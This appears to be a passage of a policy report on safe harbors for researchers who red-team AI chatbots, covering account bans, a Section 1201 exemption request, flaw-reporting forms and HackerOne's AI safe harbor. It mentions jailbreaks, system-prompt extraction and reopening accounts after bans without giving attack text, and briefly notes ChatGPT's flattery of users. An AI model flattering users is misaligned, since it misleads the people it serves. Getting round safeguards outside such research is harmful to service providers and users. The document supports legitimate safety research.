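### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were unfair.

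The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. After Southen first reported results, Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding the subscriptions. It also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen later co-wrote the safe harbor proposal with 22 others.

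A promise not to sue would not have kept any of those accounts open, and having an open account would not protect a researcher in court. To show that the legal risk was real, Longpre and colleagues cited OpenAI's claim that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The comparison is weak because the newspaper was already suing OpenAI, while the proposal concerns researchers whom a company might sue over their research.

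It is also unclear how much research the companies have prevented. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions with colleagues, which suggested that researchers might choose milder tests to avoid trouble but left out people who had decided against such research altogether. Longpre et al. also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Academics were publishing many studies of commercial chatbots at the time, but Klyman et al. reply that much of this work came from labs with direct connections to the companies. Researchers without such connections may be less willing to take the risk.

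### The request for an exemption from copyright law

Section 1201 forbids people to bypass technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but it did not clearly cover research on bias or other harmful output.

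In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws to companies, supported the petition. So did the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, and a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the safe harbor proposal. They asked for wording that would also cover research on other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

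The opponents included an app developers' association, groups representing creators, and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption was too broad and could even cover Blu-ray players with built-in AI. They also said that contracts, not Section 1201, were hindering the researchers.

The Copyright Office largely agreed with the argument about contracts. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), published that October, its head recommended refusing the request, although she considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. She examined three supposed digital locks and found that researchers were probably not breaking any of them:

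- **Accounts.** Someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Hacking the login system would be different, but nobody had proposed doing that.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher whose software waits longer between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards.** A "jailbreak" prompt is worded to get an answer that the model should refuse. The system processes it like any other prompt, so the researcher has not disabled a lock.

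The supporters' own evidence also suggested that account suspensions, rather than Section 1201, hindered research. Researchers in one study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but this did not show that they feared a copyright claim. The Office also quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

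The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but thought a researcher might violate Section 1201 by using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics' statements that the law discouraged them. The Office considered those statements too vague because nobody had named a project that Section 1201 had stopped.

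### Why some supporters welcomed the refusal

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201, and the Office largely did so in its refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "actually good news" and said that if a company threatened a researcher under Section 1201, the researcher might now be able to call the threat bogus.

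That reassurance has limits. The Office based its conclusions on the evidence in front of it and said it was not approving the practice of opening new accounts after a ban. An exemption would have given researchers a firmer defense. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. Researchers can still face claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

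The outcome may still have been better for researchers than a narrow exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office warned that exempting some tests could imply that all others were illegal, when they probably are not. It invited supporters to return in the next three-year round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work, and suggested that Congress might want to act.

### How to report a flaw

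Even with full legal protection, testers need to know where to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields, addresses this problem. The Knight Institute describes it as a call for stronger protections and better channels for reporting flaws. Longpre was again a lead author. HackerOne also backed the paper's proposals for standard report forms, clear rules of engagement and a safe harbor. Reports need to be coordinated partly because one flaw can affect several companies' models, so telling only one company may leave the others exposed.

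A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows how far practice was from that goal. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers did not know that the companies' reporting channels existed, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that works on cybersecurity, had 53. Google accepted reports on three of its four categories of prompt-based attack through its main program, but sent reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

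Their own system, FLARE-AI, uses one form for all kinds of flaws. The user first states whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Because possessing such images can be a crime even when they are kept as evidence, the form directs the user to the proper authorities in those cases instead of accepting a report. For other flaws, the user must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. The software then produces a report that the user can keep or send to several companies and public databases at once.

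This should save time for someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five chatbots. But Longpre and Zhu's team had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or faster repairs. A better form also doesn't protect the person who fills it in, and the team wrote that safe harbors "remain essential".

### HackerOne's standard promise

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt. It resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, makes limited exceptions to its terms of service, and supports the researcher if someone else sues. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls.

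New HackerOne customers adopt its older safe harbor for security research unless they opt out, but they have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's guidance says that a company cannot withdraw protection from research that has already qualified, and should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted good practice. The guidance does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

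HackerOne listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense as customers in its announcement, but did not say that any of them had adopted the AI safe harbor. The best available adoption figures are for the older safe harbor. Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), which assessed whether programs' rules were ready for AI testing tools, found in May that 171 of 590 programs (29%) had adopted it. Pwnkit did not publish its raw data, and its figure is weak evidence of how widely the AI version had been adopted, since that version was only a few months old.

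### What developers allowed in 2026

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that, at the time of the launch, OpenAI selected outside testers through an application process and assigned their projects. Some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. Such programs can give testers useful access, but they don't replace independent audits because the company chooses who takes part.

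Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith security research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers were supposed to do no more than necessary to prove that the flaw existed, and to coordinate with Anthropic before publishing. These terms suit someone who finds a way into a database better than an auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives biased advice, because estimating that takes many conversations.

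### Attempts to write protection into law

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues concluded that few had kept the promise. Several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

The memo proposed changes to two pieces of legislation. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill before Congress, included a safe harbor for research on social media, but probably did not cover services such as OpenAI's API. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add generative AI to the bill. Congress had already told the Defense Department to pay outsiders who found security flaws in the AI models it was adopting. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to extend those payments to people who found unsafe behavior. The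 payments would give people a reason to test the models, but wouldn't protect anyone who tested a commercial chatbot on their own initiative.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has said that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the CFAA, but it does not stop companies from suing them. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, and that HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. The department had not provided any by the time HackerOne launched its own framework in January 2026.

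Researchers' arguments have also reached state policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites both the safe harbor paper and the memo to Congress. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents, and the DSA gives some researchers a right to public platform data. Neither provision is a general safe harbor for someone who deliberately makes a chatbot produce forbidden answers. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described researchers' liability as a difficult question that better reporting would not resolve.

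### Whether a safe harbor would protect attackers

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise would give the attacker little protection, since it applies only to people who can later show that they followed the rules, and a company cannot excuse a crime against the public. The promise about accounts is riskier because the company has to decide while the requests are still arriving.

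Suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot how to make a toxin. If the company can't suspend the account, a criminal with a plausible cover story gets more attempts. Suspending the account first and reviewing the case afterward limits that danger but interrupts honest research. A quick appeal is therefore probably a better compromise than immunity from suspension, at least for requests whose answers could cause serious harm.

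Klyman and colleagues go too far in writing that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, which may be true of a well-funded government. But less skilled people might copy a published jailbreak that they could not have found on their own. The 90-day delay before publication reduces this risk only if the company can fix the flaw in that time. The 2024 paper more cautiously says that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

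Testing also costs the company money, because its computers have to answer every request. The U.S. Copyright Office worried that unauthorized testing on a large scale could make it harder to offer free or cheap services. This objection applies mainly to researchers who run thousands of free chats, and much less to those who pay the normal price for an API.

### Who decides, and whether the promise lasts

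In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so a company could withhold protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies no longer have this discretion. In a lawsuit, a judge could decide whether the researcher acted in good faith. But a researcher who has lost an account usually needs a decision much sooner, so an independent appeal matters more in that case.

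A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise by changing its policy. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal helps with research already done, and a written statement that the work was authorized would probably be useful in court. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the same researcher can repeat the test next year, which is a particular problem for audits that compare a chatbot before and after each update. Only a law could reliably stop every company from withdrawing protection, though Congress could repeal it.

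Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for the United States and suggested that companies might apply different policies in different countries. A researcher who works abroad or studies several companies' products could be protected for one test but not for an identical test elsewhere.

### Ordinary users and AI agents

The legal protection could cover anyone who follows the rules, including someone with no academic post. The account protection is less open, because one suggested criterion for reviewing a flagged account is whether the user belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. An independent artist such as Southen might not qualify, even though his case was part of the argument for protection.

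Many ordinary users don't need a safe harbor. People who posted ChatGPT's extravagant flattery had only asked for advice, which its rules allow. They could also publish immediately, while a researcher with a duty of confidentiality might have had to wait 90 days. Users need protection when they deliberately request forbidden output, for example to check whether a chatbot will insult people like them. A university or nonprofit could vouch for such volunteers and let them test through its API key, but they would be testing the model without some of the app's filters and instructions.

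The 2024 proposal does not exclude automated tests, and its rules would apply to the researcher who runs an AI agent. But an agent that sends thousands of harmful requests overnight looks much more like an attack than a person trying a few prompts does. The researcher would need to keep the agent within the permitted systems and stop it if it exposed private data or slowed the service for others. HackerOne's safe harbor would cover an agent that posed as a user on X only if X had adopted the safe harbor and included that part of its service.

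Registering an audit in advance would help explain the agent's behavior, but a company that knew the account and the topics could spoil the audit by treating those requests differently. An independent reviewer could instead keep the plan confidential and show it to the company only if the account was suspended.
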